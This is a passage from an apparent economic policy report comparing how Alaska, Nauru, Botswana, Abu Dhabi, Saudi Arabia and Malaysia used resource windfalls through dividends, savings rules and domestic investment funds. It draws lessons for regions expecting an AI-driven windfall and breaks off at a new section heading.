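| 2026 dividend | Amount per person | Cost to the state | Compared with the year's $4.0 billion draw |
|---|---|---|---|
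| Governor's proposal | $3,650 | $2.4 billion | 60% |
| House | $1,500 | $992 million | 25% |
| Senate | $1,000 | $674 million | 17% |
| Final | $1,200 | about $800 million | 20% |

The war that raised Norway's oil income in 2026 also raised Alaska's. Norway saved the extra money, while Alaska's schools were due to receive $115 million of nearly $600 million in oil revenue, according to Smith (2026) in *Alaska schools set to receive $115M in war-driven oil revenue bonus*. School districts needed the money, since many faced deficits, falling enrolment and closures. But a one-time payment is a poor substitute for steady funding because it can't cover a teacher's salary the following year.

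Smaller dividends have not been enough to protect services. Watson, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Impacts of Alaska Fiscal Options*, a study funded by the governor's office, found that general state spending was $2.6 billion lower in 2026 than in 2016, after inflation. Dividends account for $1 billion of the fall and the running costs of government for the rest. Among the ways of closing the deficit that the study compared, cutting state spending generally eliminates the most jobs for each $100 million saved. Cutting the dividend eliminates fewer, probably because households save some of the cash and spend some of it on goods from other states. But it is the hardest option on the poor, because each $100 million saved takes $159 from every recipient, whatever their income. An income tax would be easier on the poor and would also collect money from the many oil and fishing workers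 who live outside Alaska.

Alaska abolished its personal income tax in 1980 and has no state sales tax. Watson and colleagues call the result the "Alaska disconnect," meaning that the state's two main sources of revenue, oil and the fund, don't depend on the rest of the economy. If a software company moved to Anchorage with 500 employees, the state would have to help pay for their children's schools and include their families in the dividend, but it would collect very little from them. The government therefore has little financial reason to attract new industries. A place that uses an AI windfall to abolish its own taxes could end up in the same position.

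Alaska's economy has diversified somewhat, and tourism has grown. But more people moved out of the state than moved in every year from 2013 to 2024, and the number of residents aged 18 to 64 fell by about 30,000 in the decade after 2013. It would be unfair to blame the dividend, since oil prices collapsed in 2014, jobs were plentiful in other states, and some families probably stayed because of the yearly payment. But the figures suggest that investment income alone does not keep workers in a place with too few good jobs.

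### The case for paying cash

Supporters of the dividend can reasonably doubt that Alaska would have used the money better. In the late 1970s and 1980s the state tried hard to build new industries. In 1978 it sold about 60,000 acres near Delta Junction, in the interior, to farmers to grow barley for export, and it lent them money to clear the land. The plan needed high grain prices and a new port terminal. Prices fell, grasshoppers and bison ate part of the crop, and the grain silos in the port of Valdez never went into service. Many farmers later took federal money to leave their land unplanted. A dairy scheme at Point MacKenzie, near Anchorage, also failed within a few years. Alberta was losing money on subsidized business loans at about the same time, so bad luck in Alaska does not fully explain these failures.

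Royalties that went into the fund did far better. The fund has earned $114.5 billion since 1977, and the state has paid out $51.4 billion of that in dividends and public services, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Releases the 2026 Mid Fiscal Year Review* (2026).

Some state investments did succeed. In the late 1980s a state development agency financed a road and port for the Red Dog zinc mine in the remote northwest. The mine's operator pays to use them, and Red Dog became one of the largest zinc mines in the world. The ore was already there and the operator had committed to the project before the state built anything, whereas the barley farmers depended on customers who never came. The barley project is a good argument against letting officials pick industries, but a weak one against paying for education, because schools and the university teach skills that people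 can use in whatever industry succeeds.

The second argument for the dividend is political. Jay Hammond, the governor who pushed for it, wanted every Alaskan to have a personal stake in the fund, so that voters would punish politicians who raided it. *The Alaska Dividend Program* (2010) links the dividend's popularity to a feeling that large outside companies dominate the economy and care little about residents. In 1999, when low oil prices had left the budget in deficit, 83 percent of voters rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on government. Alberta had no regular dividend, and its government found it easy to stop deposits and spend the money.

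But Alberta's fund also had no constitutional protection, and that may matter more. New Mexico has a permanent fund dating from 1912 that mostly supports education. According to Rietveld, it held $18.6 billion in 2019 without paying a dividend. Alaska's voters also defend the yearly payment more fiercely than the savings behind it. The governor's proposal for 2026 would have used up much of the state's reserve, although it was popular with people who wanted a bigger dividend. Alaska's constitution protects the principal from such pressure, but the 5 percent limit helps protect the earnings only as long as legislators choose to respect it.

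The third argument is about fairness. Keithley (2026), in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska's response*, points out that cutting the dividend to fund government makes it harder for middle- and lower-income families to pay their bills. Watson and colleagues' figures support this. A progressive income tax would pay for a better university at less cost to the poor than cutting the dividend would, and give the state a share in the growth of new industries. Abolishing the income tax may therefore have harmed Alaska's long-term capacity more than the dividend has.

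### Nauru: losing the savings too

Nauru has about 12,000 people and an area of 21 square kilometres. Foreign companies and governments mined its phosphate, which is used to make fertilizer, from the early twentieth century. Nauru became independent in 1968 and soon took over the mine, and for a time its people were, on average, among the richest in the world. The government put part of the revenue in the Nauru Phosphate Royalties Trust, which was meant to support the country after the phosphate ran out.

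Nauru's government charged no income tax, provided free services and gave most working Nauruans a public job. It ran an airline with far more planes than its small population could fill. When phosphate income fell, the government kept spending and borrowed to cover the gap. The trust bought a 52-storey office tower in Melbourne and hotels around the Pacific, and Nauru also put money into a London musical about Leonardo da Vinci, which closed within weeks in 1993. Poor management and fraud by some advisers added to the losses. The trust was worth roughly 1.3 billion Australian dollars around 1990 and less than 150 million by 2002. Nauru could not repay its debts, and in 2004 its creditors took over the Melbourne tower and other properties.

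By then mining had stripped about four fifths of the island, leaving little land for farming. Few Nauruans had skills that another industry could use, and the government depended heavily on Australia, which paid it to hold asylum seekers. The trust had held most of its assets abroad, as economists usually advise, but nothing stopped the government from borrowing against them.

Nauru started a new trust fund in 2015 with contributions from Australia and other donors. The donors help govern it, and its rules bar withdrawals until the 2030s.

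## Botswana: mineral revenue reserved for investment

Botswana, a country of 2.6 million people north of South Africa, had a budget rule that reserved diamond revenue for investment or saving. Salaries and other running costs had to come from ordinary revenue such as taxes. The rule barred the kind of spending that ruined Nauru. The government largely followed it until the 1990s, and used the diamond money to build roads, schools and clinics in what had been one of the world's poorest countries. But few new industries developed. When demand for natural diamonds collapsed in 2023 and 2024, diamonds still made up about 80 percent of exports, and the government had already spent most of its savings.

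### How the rule worked

Large-scale diamond mining began in the early 1970s. The government and the diamond company De Beers each own half of Debswana, which runs the main mines. Between 1980 and 1997 the government collected about 75 percent of the mines' resource rent, which is the income left after all costs and a normal profit. Officials treated this money as the proceeds of selling an asset and wanted to invest all of it in other assets, as Hartwick's rule recommends.

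In the mid-1990s the government began to check its budgets with a single figure, the Sustainable Budget Index (SBI):

*SBI* = non-investment spending ÷ non-mineral revenue

If the index is 1 or less, ordinary revenue covers all spending except investment, so all the diamond revenue can go into assets. If it is above 1, diamond revenue is paying for some running costs.

Non-investment spending excludes the development budget, which pays for capital projects, and 30 percent of the recurrent budget, which pays for day-to-day services. Education and health made up about that share, and the government regarded them as investment in people. Teachers create lasting skills, but the 30 percent is a fixed allowance, so a general pay rise for civil servants counts as 30 percent investment even if no school gets an extra teacher.

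Figures in the Bank of Botswana's *Annual Report 2025* are enough to calculate the index for the budget year to March 2026. The revised budget had recurrent spending of P74.0 billion (one pula is about 7 US cents). Subtracting 30 percent leaves P51.8 billion of non-investment spending. Non-mineral revenue was P59.2 billion, so the index was 51.8 ÷ 59.2, or 0.88. The budget passed the test easily, yet it had a deficit of P25.5 billion, or 9.3 percent of GDP.

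This is possible because the index does not limit investment. The budget included about P45 billion of spending that counts as investment, but the government had only about P19 billion to pay for it, from minerals and what was left of its other revenue. Borrowing and savings had to cover the rest. Without the allowance for education and health, the index would have been 1.25.

The allowance mattered in the early years too. The index stayed well below 1 until the 1990s and first passed it in 1994, but without the allowance it would have averaged 1.07 from 1976 to 2001. Some of the capital spending was also doubtful as investment. Defence took 11 percent of the development budget over those 25 years, and agriculture and social welfare, which included drought relief, took another 12 percent. If none of this spending counted as investment, the index for 2001 would have been 1.21.

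A development plan that began in 2017 kept the principle and divided the mineral revenue between two uses. Up to 60 percent was for physical and human capital and up to 40 percent for financial assets, according to PEFA's *Botswana 2020*, an international assessment of the country's public finances.

Botswana's main savings fund, the Pula Fund, works differently from Norway's or Alaska's. The central bank set it up in 1994 and invests it in foreign shares and bonds. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) pointed out in 2024 that the fund, though often called a sovereign wealth fund, has no general rules for deposits or withdrawals. The central bank moves in whatever foreign currency the country doesn't need for its current transactions. The government can't draw on the fund directly and has only an indirect claim through a savings account in pula at the central bank. The fund is supposed to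 save for future generations, but it also backs the exchange rate when exports fall, and these two jobs can conflict.

### What the diamonds paid for

Botswana's paved roads grew from 23 kilometres in 1970 to 2,311 in 1990, and the share of people with safe drinking water rose from 29 to 90 percent over the same period. At independence in 1966, only 22 Botswanans had a university degree and about 100 had finished secondary school. The government abolished fees for primary school in 1980 and for secondary school later in the decade. By 1997, 77 percent of women could read. HIV then infected roughly a quarter of adults, and in 2002 Botswana started Africa's first national programme of free HIV treatment with help from donors.

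Income also rose: the World Bank moved Botswana into its upper-middle-income group in the 1990s, and income per head has been higher than South Africa's since the early 2000s, according to Gaafar, Massetti and colleagues (2025), in *Botswana Selected Issues*, a set of IMF studies. National wealth accounts show that the country also replaced some of the mineral wealth it extracted with other assets. Non-mineral wealth per person rose from about P7,000 in 1980 to about P26,000 in 1997, adjusted for inflation. This includes buildings, machinery, roads and the government's net foreign assets, but the accounts value public buildings at cost, whether or not they are useful.

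Worryingly, the same accounts show that the share of the country's total wealth held by private companies and homeowners fell from 29 percent in 1980 to 22 percent in 1997. Later evidence is also discouraging, with manufacturing making up only about 5 percent of the economy. Gaafar and colleagues also report that Botswana fell from about 92nd in 2000 to 102nd in 2023 on Harvard's Economic Complexity Index, which ranks countries by how many products they export and how few other countries can make them.

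Unemployment was 27.6 percent in early 2024, and 38.2 percent among young people. According to the Bank of Botswana, most of the unemployed had been to secondary school, and the next largest group had been to college or university. The country had invested heavily in education but had too few employers who could use educated workers.

### Why new industries did not follow

One reason Botswana has little manufacturing is its small market. A factory in Gaborone, the capital, has few customers at home and must compete for them with much larger South African factories, because the two countries belong to the same customs union. Goods exported overseas must first travel a long way overland. A Hyundai plant that assembled cars in Gaborone for the South African market went into liquidation in 2000. But market size can't be the whole explanation, because Lesotho and Eswatini are smaller still and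 belong to the same customs union, yet manufacturing makes up over 30 percent of their economies.

Botswana is also an expensive place to produce. Diamonds earned so much foreign currency that the central bank could keep the pula strong enough to hurt other exporters, a form of Dutch disease. The IMF's *Botswana 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2025), a regular review of the economy, estimated that the pula was 10.5 percent overvalued in 2024. The central bank had aimed to keep the real exchange rate steady, and by its own measure it did. But an IMF measure based on labour costs and non-diamond trade showed that Botswana's prices had risen 22 percent against its competitors' since 2013.

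Public sector pay adds to these costs. The government's wage bill is more than 13 percent of GDP and takes 58 percent of tax revenue, because the state employs many people and pays them relatively well. Private firms have to compete with that pay, and a graduate may reasonably prefer to wait for a government job.

Many public projects also earned little. From 1973 to 1996 the government spent the equivalent of more than 40 percent of farm output on supporting agriculture, about ten times the normal level, and spending on crops appears to have exceeded the value of the harvest. Agriculture still shrank to less than 4 percent of GDP. Ministries built new headquarters while existing buildings went without maintenance. In the late 1990s the government tried to catch up on delayed projects by starting many at once, which raised costs and lowered the quality of the work. When officials proposed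 slowing down, parliament refused because members did not want to lose projects in their areas. The diamond money made this easier, since nobody had to choose between projects.

In a 2023 World Bank survey of 622 firms in Botswana, a quarter named access to finance as their biggest problem, and others named corruption, difficulty getting land and unreliable electricity. Only about 8 percent of small and medium-sized firms had a bank loan in 2019. The IMF estimates that closing half the gap with better-run economies in governance, business regulation and openness to trade could raise growth by 1.2 percent at first and 2.0 percent over the medium term. Most of those reforms cost little compared with roads, so a large investment budget cannot replace them.

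The government did attract some diamond-related business. In 2013 De Beers moved its sales of rough stones from London to Gaborone, which brought in traders and sorting work. But this tied more of the economy to diamonds. In 2024, when mining output fell 24 percent, diamond trading fell 34 percent.

### The slump and the savings

Lab-grown diamonds are chemically identical to mined ones, and their wholesale price has fallen by 90 percent since 2019. A one-carat natural stone sells for about $4,220 and a lab-grown one for $800. Demand from China weakened at the same time. Botswana's diamond output fell from 25.1 million carats in 2023 to 17.9 million in 2024. The country's economy shrank by 2.8 percent in 2024 and 0.7 percent in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Botswana central bank governor urges structural reforms to diversify economy* (2026).

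The effect on the budget was much larger. The IMF published these figures in late 2025, so the last row is a projection.

| Budget year, from April | Mineral revenue (% of GDP) | Budget balance (% of GDP) | Net government debt (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022/23 | 13.3 | 0.0 | 15.5 |
| 2023/24 | 6.7 | −4.3 | 19.2 |
| 2024/25 | 1.9 | −7.1 | 30.0 |
| 2025/26 | 3.0 | −8.8 | 38.0 |

In 2001 the government was a net creditor, with savings worth 71 percent of GDP. By 2022/23, a good year for diamonds, it was already a net debtor, so most of the savings were gone before the slump began. The IMF attributes the loss to the 2008 financial crisis, a fall in the diamond market in 2014 and the pandemic, but also to the government's failure to cut spending as mineral revenue gradually declined.

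The slump then drained the Pula Fund, which had no withdrawal rule. The fund held P53.7 billion in July 2024 and P26.1 billion a year later, according to the Bank of Botswana's *Statement of Financial Position* (2025). Nearly P9 billion of the decline went into a part of the reserves that is easier to spend, but the central bank's total foreign assets still fell by more than a quarter because importers and the government needed foreign currency that diamonds no longer supplied. At the end of 2025 the reserves covered 5.5 months of imports, down from more than 18 months ten years earlier, and would have covered less without new foreign loans.

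Selling the fund's assets also brought money into the budget. The central bank paid the government P7.3 billion in 2025, up from P4.1 billion the year before. Econsult, a consulting firm, attributes much of this to one-off profits on the assets sold. *BoB’s record P7 billion payout to govt came at a cost* (Manenye, 2026) puts those gains at P5.6 billion and reports that the bank's finance chief warned that those assets can no longer earn anything. The budget index counts payments from the central bank as non-mineral revenue, so a government that runs down its diamond savings can appear to cover its running costs from ordinary income.

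In September 2026 the finance minister cut the forecast deficit for the year to March 2027 from the budget's 8.9 percent of GDP to 3.1 percent, because of spending restraint and higher revenue from the central bank, according to Reuters' *Botswana sharply reduces budget deficit forecast on revenue boost from central bank* (2026). The Pula Fund had recovered a little, to P29.1 billion in March 2026, as Your Botswana's *Botswana foreign reserves tick up* reports. That is about $800 for each resident, compared with $410,000 in Norway.

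President Duma Boko, who took office in November 2024, has responded with new funds. In September 2025 the government launched a sovereign wealth fund that could put mineral revenue into strategic investments, and a programme of about 200 projects that private investors are supposed to mostly finance. A second fund, Diamonds for Development, received its first P1 billion in October 2026 to invest outside mining, according to Botswana Daily News (2026). De Beers supplied the money, which equals about 0.4 percent of GDP, while yearly mineral revenue had fallen by about 11 percent of GDP in two years.

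In November 2026 Boko announced that Botswana would also double its stake in the diamond producer De Beers to 30 percent. allAfrica's *Botswana's Boko Doubles Down on Diamond Industry* (2026) quotes an analyst who called it "a gamble with the odds heavily stacked against Botswana". A year earlier, the IMF had advised against a larger stake because the budget was weak and the country already depended too much on diamonds. The purchase could pay off if natural diamonds recover, but if they don't, the government will lose on both its shares and its mining revenue.

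### What the rule secured and what it left open

Botswana's rule got money into investment. The development budget averaged 38 percent of government spending from 1976 to 2000, a high share for any country, so the windfall is easier to trace than Norway's. The roads and schools it funded kept their value after diamonds lost value, and the economy outside mining still grew by 2.8 percent in 2024. But part of that growth depends on the state. The IMF links the weakness outside mining in 2025 to government spending restraint and late payments.

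Investment also creates running costs, such as teachers' salaries and road repairs, which under the rule had to be paid from non-mineral revenue. That works only if the investment raises enough new tax revenue. The development budget has now fallen to less than a quarter of spending, because salaries and services take most of the rest. Non-mineral revenue is P59.2 billion, but P24.9 billion of that is Botswana's share of customs and excise duties from its customs union with South Africa. The remainder, which includes payments from the central bank, covers less than half of the recurrent budget. Judged by the revenue it raises itself, Botswana built less lasting capacity than one would expect from its roads and schools.

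The rule could not correct this, because compliance depended on how spending was labeled. The government never had to show that a project earned more than it cost, or more than the same money would have earned in the Pula Fund. A region that reserved an AI windfall for investment would face the same problem with retraining. Under a rule like Botswana's, a course for displaced office workers would count as investment in the year the region paid for it, whether or not any of them found a job.

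## Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia: funds told to diversify the economy

Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia used oil money to own companies, whereas Botswana's government built roads and schools and hoped that private firms would follow. Their funds, Mubadala and the Public Investment Fund (PIF), buy or start companies at home, and have to make a profit while reducing the economy's dependence on oil. Mubadala has helped to build an aluminium industry that sells worldwide. PIF has spent far more at home, with weaker returns, and has shrunk or postponed several of its largest projects. Both economies have grown outside oil, but oil money still pays for much of that growth.

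### How a domestic investment mandate works

Under a domestic investment mandate, the government gives the fund cash or shares in state companies, and the fund takes equity in new industries, so it shares in their profits and losses. Governments do this because new industries often get stuck at the start. A car maker won't open a plant where there are no parts suppliers or trained mechanics, and nobody opens a parts factory or training centre where there is no car maker. A fund can pay for all three at once and wait twenty years for a return. If the companies succeed, it can sell its shares and invest in other new industries.

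*Strategic investment funds*, a World Bank paper by Halland, Noel and colleagues, describes the need to meet economic policy goals and earn commercial returns as a "double bottom line". The two goals can conflict, and having both makes managers hard to judge, because a manager can defend a factory's losses by pointing to the jobs it provides, or job cuts by pointing to the profit. Norway avoids the problem by keeping its main fund's money abroad.

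One solution is to decide in advance how much return the fund will give up. In *Sovereign Wealth Funds and Long-Term Development Finance* (2014), Gelb, Tordo and Halland suggest that a fund could accept, for example, 2 percent a year after inflation over 20 years on a domestic project when foreign assets would earn 4 percent. On an investment of $1 billion, the fund would have $1.49 billion at the end instead of $2.19 billion. The missing $700 million is worth about $320 million today, discounted at 4 percent. If the project creates 2,000 lasting jobs, the hidden subsidy is $160,000 per job, and the government can ask whether training or a tax cut would have done more for the same money.

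### Mubadala's four industries

Abu Dhabi, the emirate with most of the oil in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), founded Mubadala in 2002. It also saves abroad through a separate, larger fund, the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, so a failure at Mubadala would not wipe out its savings.

Mubadala held $385 billion at the end of 2025 and reported returns of 10.7 percent a year over five years and 10.3 percent over ten. These figures are weak evidence about its domestic companies, because only 24 percent of the portfolio is in the UAE and 44 percent is in North America, according to EnterpriseAM. Mubadala stopped publishing its annual revenue and profit in 2021, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Mubadala records growth in assets, proceeds and deployments in 2025*.

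Aluminium is Mubadala's clearest industrial success at home. Dubai had run a smelter since 1979, and Mubadala joined it in building a second one at Al Taweelah, in Abu Dhabi, which began production in 2009. The two businesses later merged into Emirates Global Aluminium (EGA), which Mubadala owns equally with a Dubai state fund. In 2025 EGA made an underlying profit of $1.34 billion and paid its owners $1 billion, according to Gulf Today's *Emirates Global Aluminium posts Dhs4.93 billion underlying net profit* (2026). Its total profit was only $578 million because of losses on a mining business in Guinea whose licence the government had taken away.

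EGA's engineers also developed their own smelting technology and licensed it to a competitor in Bahrain, and the company is now planning a smelter in the United States. These are good signs of lasting skills. But smelting uses a lot of electricity, which EGA generates itself from natural gas. Aluminium counts as a non-oil industry, but part of its advantage comes from the country's gas.

A factory at home is also exposed to the same regional dangers as an oil field. On 28 March 2026, Iranian missiles and drones hit EGA's Al Taweelah site. Argus Media's *Al Taweelah smelter repair to take up to a year* (2026) reports EGA's estimate that restoring full production could take up to 12 months. EGA made 1 million tonnes of cast metal in the first half of 2026, down from 1.42 million a year earlier. Its profit still rose 34 percent, according to AlCircle's *EGA records 34% rise in net profit in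 H1 2026*, probably because the war pushed up aluminium prices.

Mubadala's aerospace company, Strata, has made composite parts for Airbus and Boeing in the inland city of Al Ain since 2010. Both companies sell aircraft to the Emirates' state-owned airlines, which gave Abu Dhabi some leverage over them, much as the right to award oil fields gave Norway leverage over foreign oil companies. By the late 2010s Emiratis, most of them women, made up about half of Strata's staff, which is unusual in a country where foreigners do most private-sector work.

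In semiconductors, by contrast, the fund invested in an industry that stayed abroad. In 2009 an Abu Dhabi state company that later became part of Mubadala took over the factories of the American chipmaker AMD and turned them into GlobalFoundries. A planned plant in Abu Dhabi was never built. GlobalFoundries makes its chips in the United States, Germany and Singapore, and in 2018 it stopped competing to make the most advanced ones. Mubadala sold some shares to the public in 2021 and still owned about four fifths of the company in 2025. The investment may prove sound, but it has led to few chipmaking careers for Emiratis.

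Masdar, the renewable energy company that Abu Dhabi founded in 2006, has had mixed results. It became a large international developer of wind and solar farms, but Masdar City, the carbon-free town it was supposed to finish by 2016, is still far from complete. In 2025 Masdar broke ground on a solar and battery project that should supply 1 gigawatt around the clock. Mubadala now owns Masdar jointly with Abu Dhabi's national oil company and main utility.

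Mubadala estimates that its UAE investments added 45 billion dirhams ($12 billion) to GDP in 2025, or 5.7 percent of Abu Dhabi's non-oil economy. It also estimates that they supported 98,000 jobs, including indirect ones such as those at suppliers, up 51 percent from 2021. Some of these people would have found other work without the fund, so its real contribution to employment is smaller.

### The bet on AI

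In March 2024 Mubadala and G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, founded MGX to invest in AI. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi's $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026) reports that MGX aims to reach more than $100 billion in assets. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Abu Dhabi's MGX Closes $49B AI Fund, Exceeding Target* reports that its first fund closed at $49 billion and has invested in 14 companies, including OpenAI, SpaceX, TikTok and the data centre firm Khazna. MGX has also invested in Anthropic.

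Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's MGX secures $50B for AI investments* presents MGX's investments as part of a plan to diversify the economy through AI. MGX does diversify the government's wealth, but most of its best-known companies, such as GlobalFoundries, do their research and hire their engineers abroad. Khazna is an exception because it builds data centres in the UAE, but data centres need few workers once they are running.

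MGX's holdings may also be less varied than they look. The International Forum of Sovereign Wealth Funds points out in *Concentration and Convergence* (2026) that money invested in AI software largely pays for data centres, chips and electricity. A fund that owns AI firms, power plants and data centres may therefore have made one large bet on demand for computing. An oil state can tolerate some of this risk, since oil and AI revenue don't usually collapse together. A government whose windfall comes from AI would lose revenue and savings at the same time in an AI downturn. The same risk applies to a growth account fed by chip profits, like South Korea's.

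### The Public Investment Fund

Saudi Arabia created PIF in 1971 as an arm of its finance ministry. In 2015 it moved the fund to a council led by Mohammed bin Salman, now crown prince and prime minister, who also chairs PIF's board. The fund became the main tool of Vision 2030, the plan to end the country's dependence on oil. According to its annual report, PIF (2026), the fund holds 76 percent of its assets in local investments and 20 percent in foreign ones, nearly the reverse of Mubadala's mix.

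PIF has no deposit rule like Norway's or Alaska's. Its money comes from government injections, state assets, borrowing and its own earnings. In 2024, for example, the government gave PIF's companies another 8 percent of the oil company Saudi Aramco, and the value of the fund's Saudi shareholdings rose from $207 billion to $330 billion. PIF's total assets have grown from $150 billion in 2015 to about $900 billion, but transfers like this one account for a large part of the growth. Energy still makes up 28 percent of its holdings.

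PIF's return has averaged 5.8 percent a year since September 2017, down from an average of 7.2 percent a year earlier. The drop implies that the fund lost about 4 percent in 2025. Its companies' combined net profit more than doubled to $17 billion that year, but PIF marked down the value of some assets.

The government set 2025 targets for both the fund and the wider economy. Saba and Ramadan's *Saudi PIF assets reach $910bln in 2025* gives the results for total assets, non-oil output and foreign investment, and Zawya's *Saudi Vision 2030 enters final phase with 93% of KPIs meeting targets* gives the jobs figure.

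| Goal for 2025 | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PIF's total assets | $1.09 trillion | $910 billion |
| Jobs created by PIF | 1.8 million, direct and indirect | more than 1 million since 2018 |
| PIF's contribution to non-oil GDP, 2021–25 | $320 billion | $342 billion |
| Saudi non-oil GDP | $904 billion | $892 billion |
| Foreign direct investment | 3.4% of GDP | 2.8% of GDP |

PIF beat its target for non-oil output, but this is a gross figure, which includes the output of banks and telephone companies that operated long before PIF took on its new role. PIF invested $199 billion at home from 2021 to 2025, and the economy might also have grown if the government had spent that money another way or left it abroad.

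The most visible failures are among the "giga-projects", new cities and resorts that PIF builds largely from nothing. In 2021 the crown prince presented The Line, a 170-kilometre-long city in Neom, a development zone in the northwest, and the 2022 design was for nine million people. By 2024 the plan was reportedly to finish only 2.4 kilometres by 2030, and in September 2025 work reportedly stopped. In January 2026 the government suspended the Mukaab, a 400-metre cube in Riyadh, and the organizers postponed the 2029 Asian Winter Games, which a Neom ski resort was due to host. Middle East Online's *Saudi PIF assets reach $910 billion in 2025, below Vision 2030 target* (2026) links the fund's missed asset target to this "recalibration". PIF valued its giga-projects at $64 billion at the end of 2023 and about $60 billion at the end of 2025, despite two more years of construction.

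The smaller industrial projects look more promising. A plant in Neom that will make hydrogen with renewable energy is more than 90 percent complete, and PIF and Hyundai have started building a car factory on the Red Sea coast. Botswana's Hyundai plant failed, but Saudi Arabia has a much larger market. However, the state is often the customer as well as the investor. Lucid, an American electric car maker that PIF controls, opened a Saudi assembly plant in 2023 with an agreement to sell the government up to 100,000 cars over ten years. The plant still has to show that it can sell cars to buyers who are free to choose other brands.

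PIF is also investing in AI through its company HUMAIN, which is building data centres with a planned capacity of 1.9 gigawatts by 2030. HUMAIN had a little over 500 professional staff in 2025. Its customers may create many more jobs, but a country that needs work for young people can't rely on data centres to employ them directly.

PIF's strategy for 2026 to 2030 puts more weight on financial returns and private investors. It also divides the fund into three portfolios, for domestic economic development, large strategic companies and purely financial investments. If PIF publishes separate results for each, outsiders will at last be able to see what the development projects cost.

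### What the non-oil share hides

Zawya reports that non-oil activities made up 55 percent of Saudi GDP in 2025. The $892 billion in the table is 68 percent of GDP, probably because it also counts government services. Abu Dhabi puts its non-oil share at just under 55 percent.

These shares can rise without any new industry. Suppose an economy produces 40 units from oil and 60 from everything else, and the government cuts oil production by a quarter to support the price. Oil output falls to 30, and the non-oil share rises from 60 to 67 percent, although non-oil output has not grown. Saudi Arabia does sometimes cut its oil production.

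A more serious problem is that non-oil GDP, like Norway's mainland GDP, includes activity that oil pays for. When PIF uses oil money to build an opera house, the contractor's output counts as non-oil GDP, and so does its workers' spending on meals and rent. Saudi Arabia's government still got about 60 percent of its revenue from oil in 2024, so its ability to keep buying from these firms depends on the oil price.

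Exports are a better test because foreigners have no reason to buy a product just to support the Saudi economy. Oil made up about three quarters of Saudi Arabia's goods exports in 2016 and more than 70 percent in 2024. Chemicals and plastics, mostly made from oil and gas, were the largest part of the rest. Tourism has done better. Foreign visitors spent about $41 billion in 2024, although many were pilgrims who would have come to Mecca without the fund. In the UAE, aluminium is the largest industrial export after oil and gas, so Mubadala can point to an industry that passes this test.

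The evidence on productivity is less encouraging. For decades before these programmes, the Gulf's non-oil economies grew mainly by adding capital and low-paid foreign workers, and output per worker stagnated or fell. Mubadala's figures imply about $125,000 of output for each job it supports. That is high, but smelters and solar farms produce a lot per worker because they use so much equipment. Productivity growth without ever more equipment would be better evidence that people and firms are learning.

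Saudi Arabia's strongest results are in the employment of its citizens. Unemployment among Saudis fell from more than 12 percent in 2016 to about 7 percent in 2025, and the share of Saudi women who work or are looking for work rose from under 20 percent to about 35 percent. PIF's new hotels, shops and offices probably helped. But the government also made private firms hire more Saudis and, in 2018, allowed women to drive, which would have raised employment without a fund. The UAE used hiring quotas, fines and wage subsidies to raise the number of Emiratis in private companies to more than 150,000 by mid-2025. A job that needs a permanent subsidy is partly a cushion, though the person doing it may still gain skills.

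### The World Bank's conditions

Gelb and colleagues accept the case for investing at home where capital is scarce, but consider the risks large, because the same government promotes the projects and owns the fund. They suggest several conditions to limit the damage:

- The fund should choose projects mainly for their financial return, at or near market rates, and disclose any it accepts below that.
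- It should invest alongside private or international partners, normally as a minority shareholder, so that someone else with money at stake also examines the project.
- It must not pay for public spending that would otherwise have to go through the budget and parliament.
- It should have professional managers, an independent board and published accounts for each investment.
- It should have no quota for domestic investment, since a boom would then force it to buy bad projects.

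A study of 29 sovereign funds supports the concern about politics. Funds with politicians involved in management made 45 percent of their investments at home, compared with 31 percent for funds without politicians and 8 percent for funds with external managers. The funds with politicians involved also tended to buy into industries whose share prices then fell relative to earnings.

The third condition would rule out schools and training courses as investments for an AI fund. They may be excellent for society, but they earn the fund nothing, so Gelb and colleagues would leave them to the ordinary budget. A fund that followed their advice could still own part of a local company, and its profits could help pay for retraining.

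Neither Gulf fund fully meets these conditions. Senior members of the ruling families chair both, and PIF owns 70 percent of its venture with Hyundai and has built most of Neom alone. PIF's opera house and the site for the 2030 World Expo look more like public works than commercial projects. Mubadala's success with aluminium shows that private shareholders are not always essential. EGA has none, but it sells at a world price, so its owners soon find out whether it is competitive. People outside the government have no comparable way to judge The Line.

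Two smaller examples show what the conditions can achieve. In 2009 New Zealand's finance minister asked the country's pension fund to raise its domestic investments from 18 to 40 percent of the total. The independent board replied that the law required it to invest on a commercial basis and refused to promise any increase. Israel's Yozma programme used private partners instead of a strict board. According to Saylor Academy's *Strategic Investment Funds*, which reproduces Halland and colleagues' paper, from 1993 the government offered foreign venture investors $8 million for every $12 million of their own if they worked with an Israeli firm. The programme cost $100 million. Israel had no venture capital industry at the start, and by 2012 it had the largest in the world relative to GDP. But it already had skilled engineers and a strong research base, so a shortage of finance was what held the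 industry back.

The Gulf's advantage is mostly the size of its windfall. *Learning from the right sovereign wealth funds*, an opinion column in The Korea Times, argues that neither Canada nor the United States can match the decades of oil surpluses behind these funds. A region with a few billion dollars could not survive a mistake as large as The Line.

### Malaysia's 1MDB

Malaysia's government set up 1Malaysia Development Berhad (1MDB) in 2009 to attract foreign investment and develop industry and property. It had no windfall to invest and relied mainly on borrowing, including $6.5 billion in bonds arranged by Goldman Sachs. Najib Razak, the prime minister, was also finance minister and chaired the fund's board of advisers, so he was in charge of the fund he should have been checking. According to US prosecutors, officials and their associates stole more than $4.5 billion between 2009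 and 2015. They spent some of the money on a yacht, paintings, luxury homes and financing the film *The Wolf of Wall Street*. Hundreds of millions of dollars went into Najib's bank accounts.

On paper, 1MDB had the partners that the World Bank's conditions call for. The first partner was a little-known oil company, and most of the $1 billion that 1MDB put into their joint venture never reached it. Another partner, an Abu Dhabi state fund, guaranteed some of 1MDB's bonds. Part of the bond money went to a shell company with almost the same name as the fund's subsidiary. The Abu Dhabi fund merged into Mubadala in 2017, and in 2023 Malaysia announced that it would receive $1.8 billion in a settlement. Readers of 1MDB's accounts had little warning, because it changed auditors repeatedly and published its results late.

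Najib lost the 2018 election, and courts later sent him to prison. Malaysian taxpayers are still covering much of 1MDB's debt.

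## Minnesota, Kentucky and Brazil: money returned to producing regions

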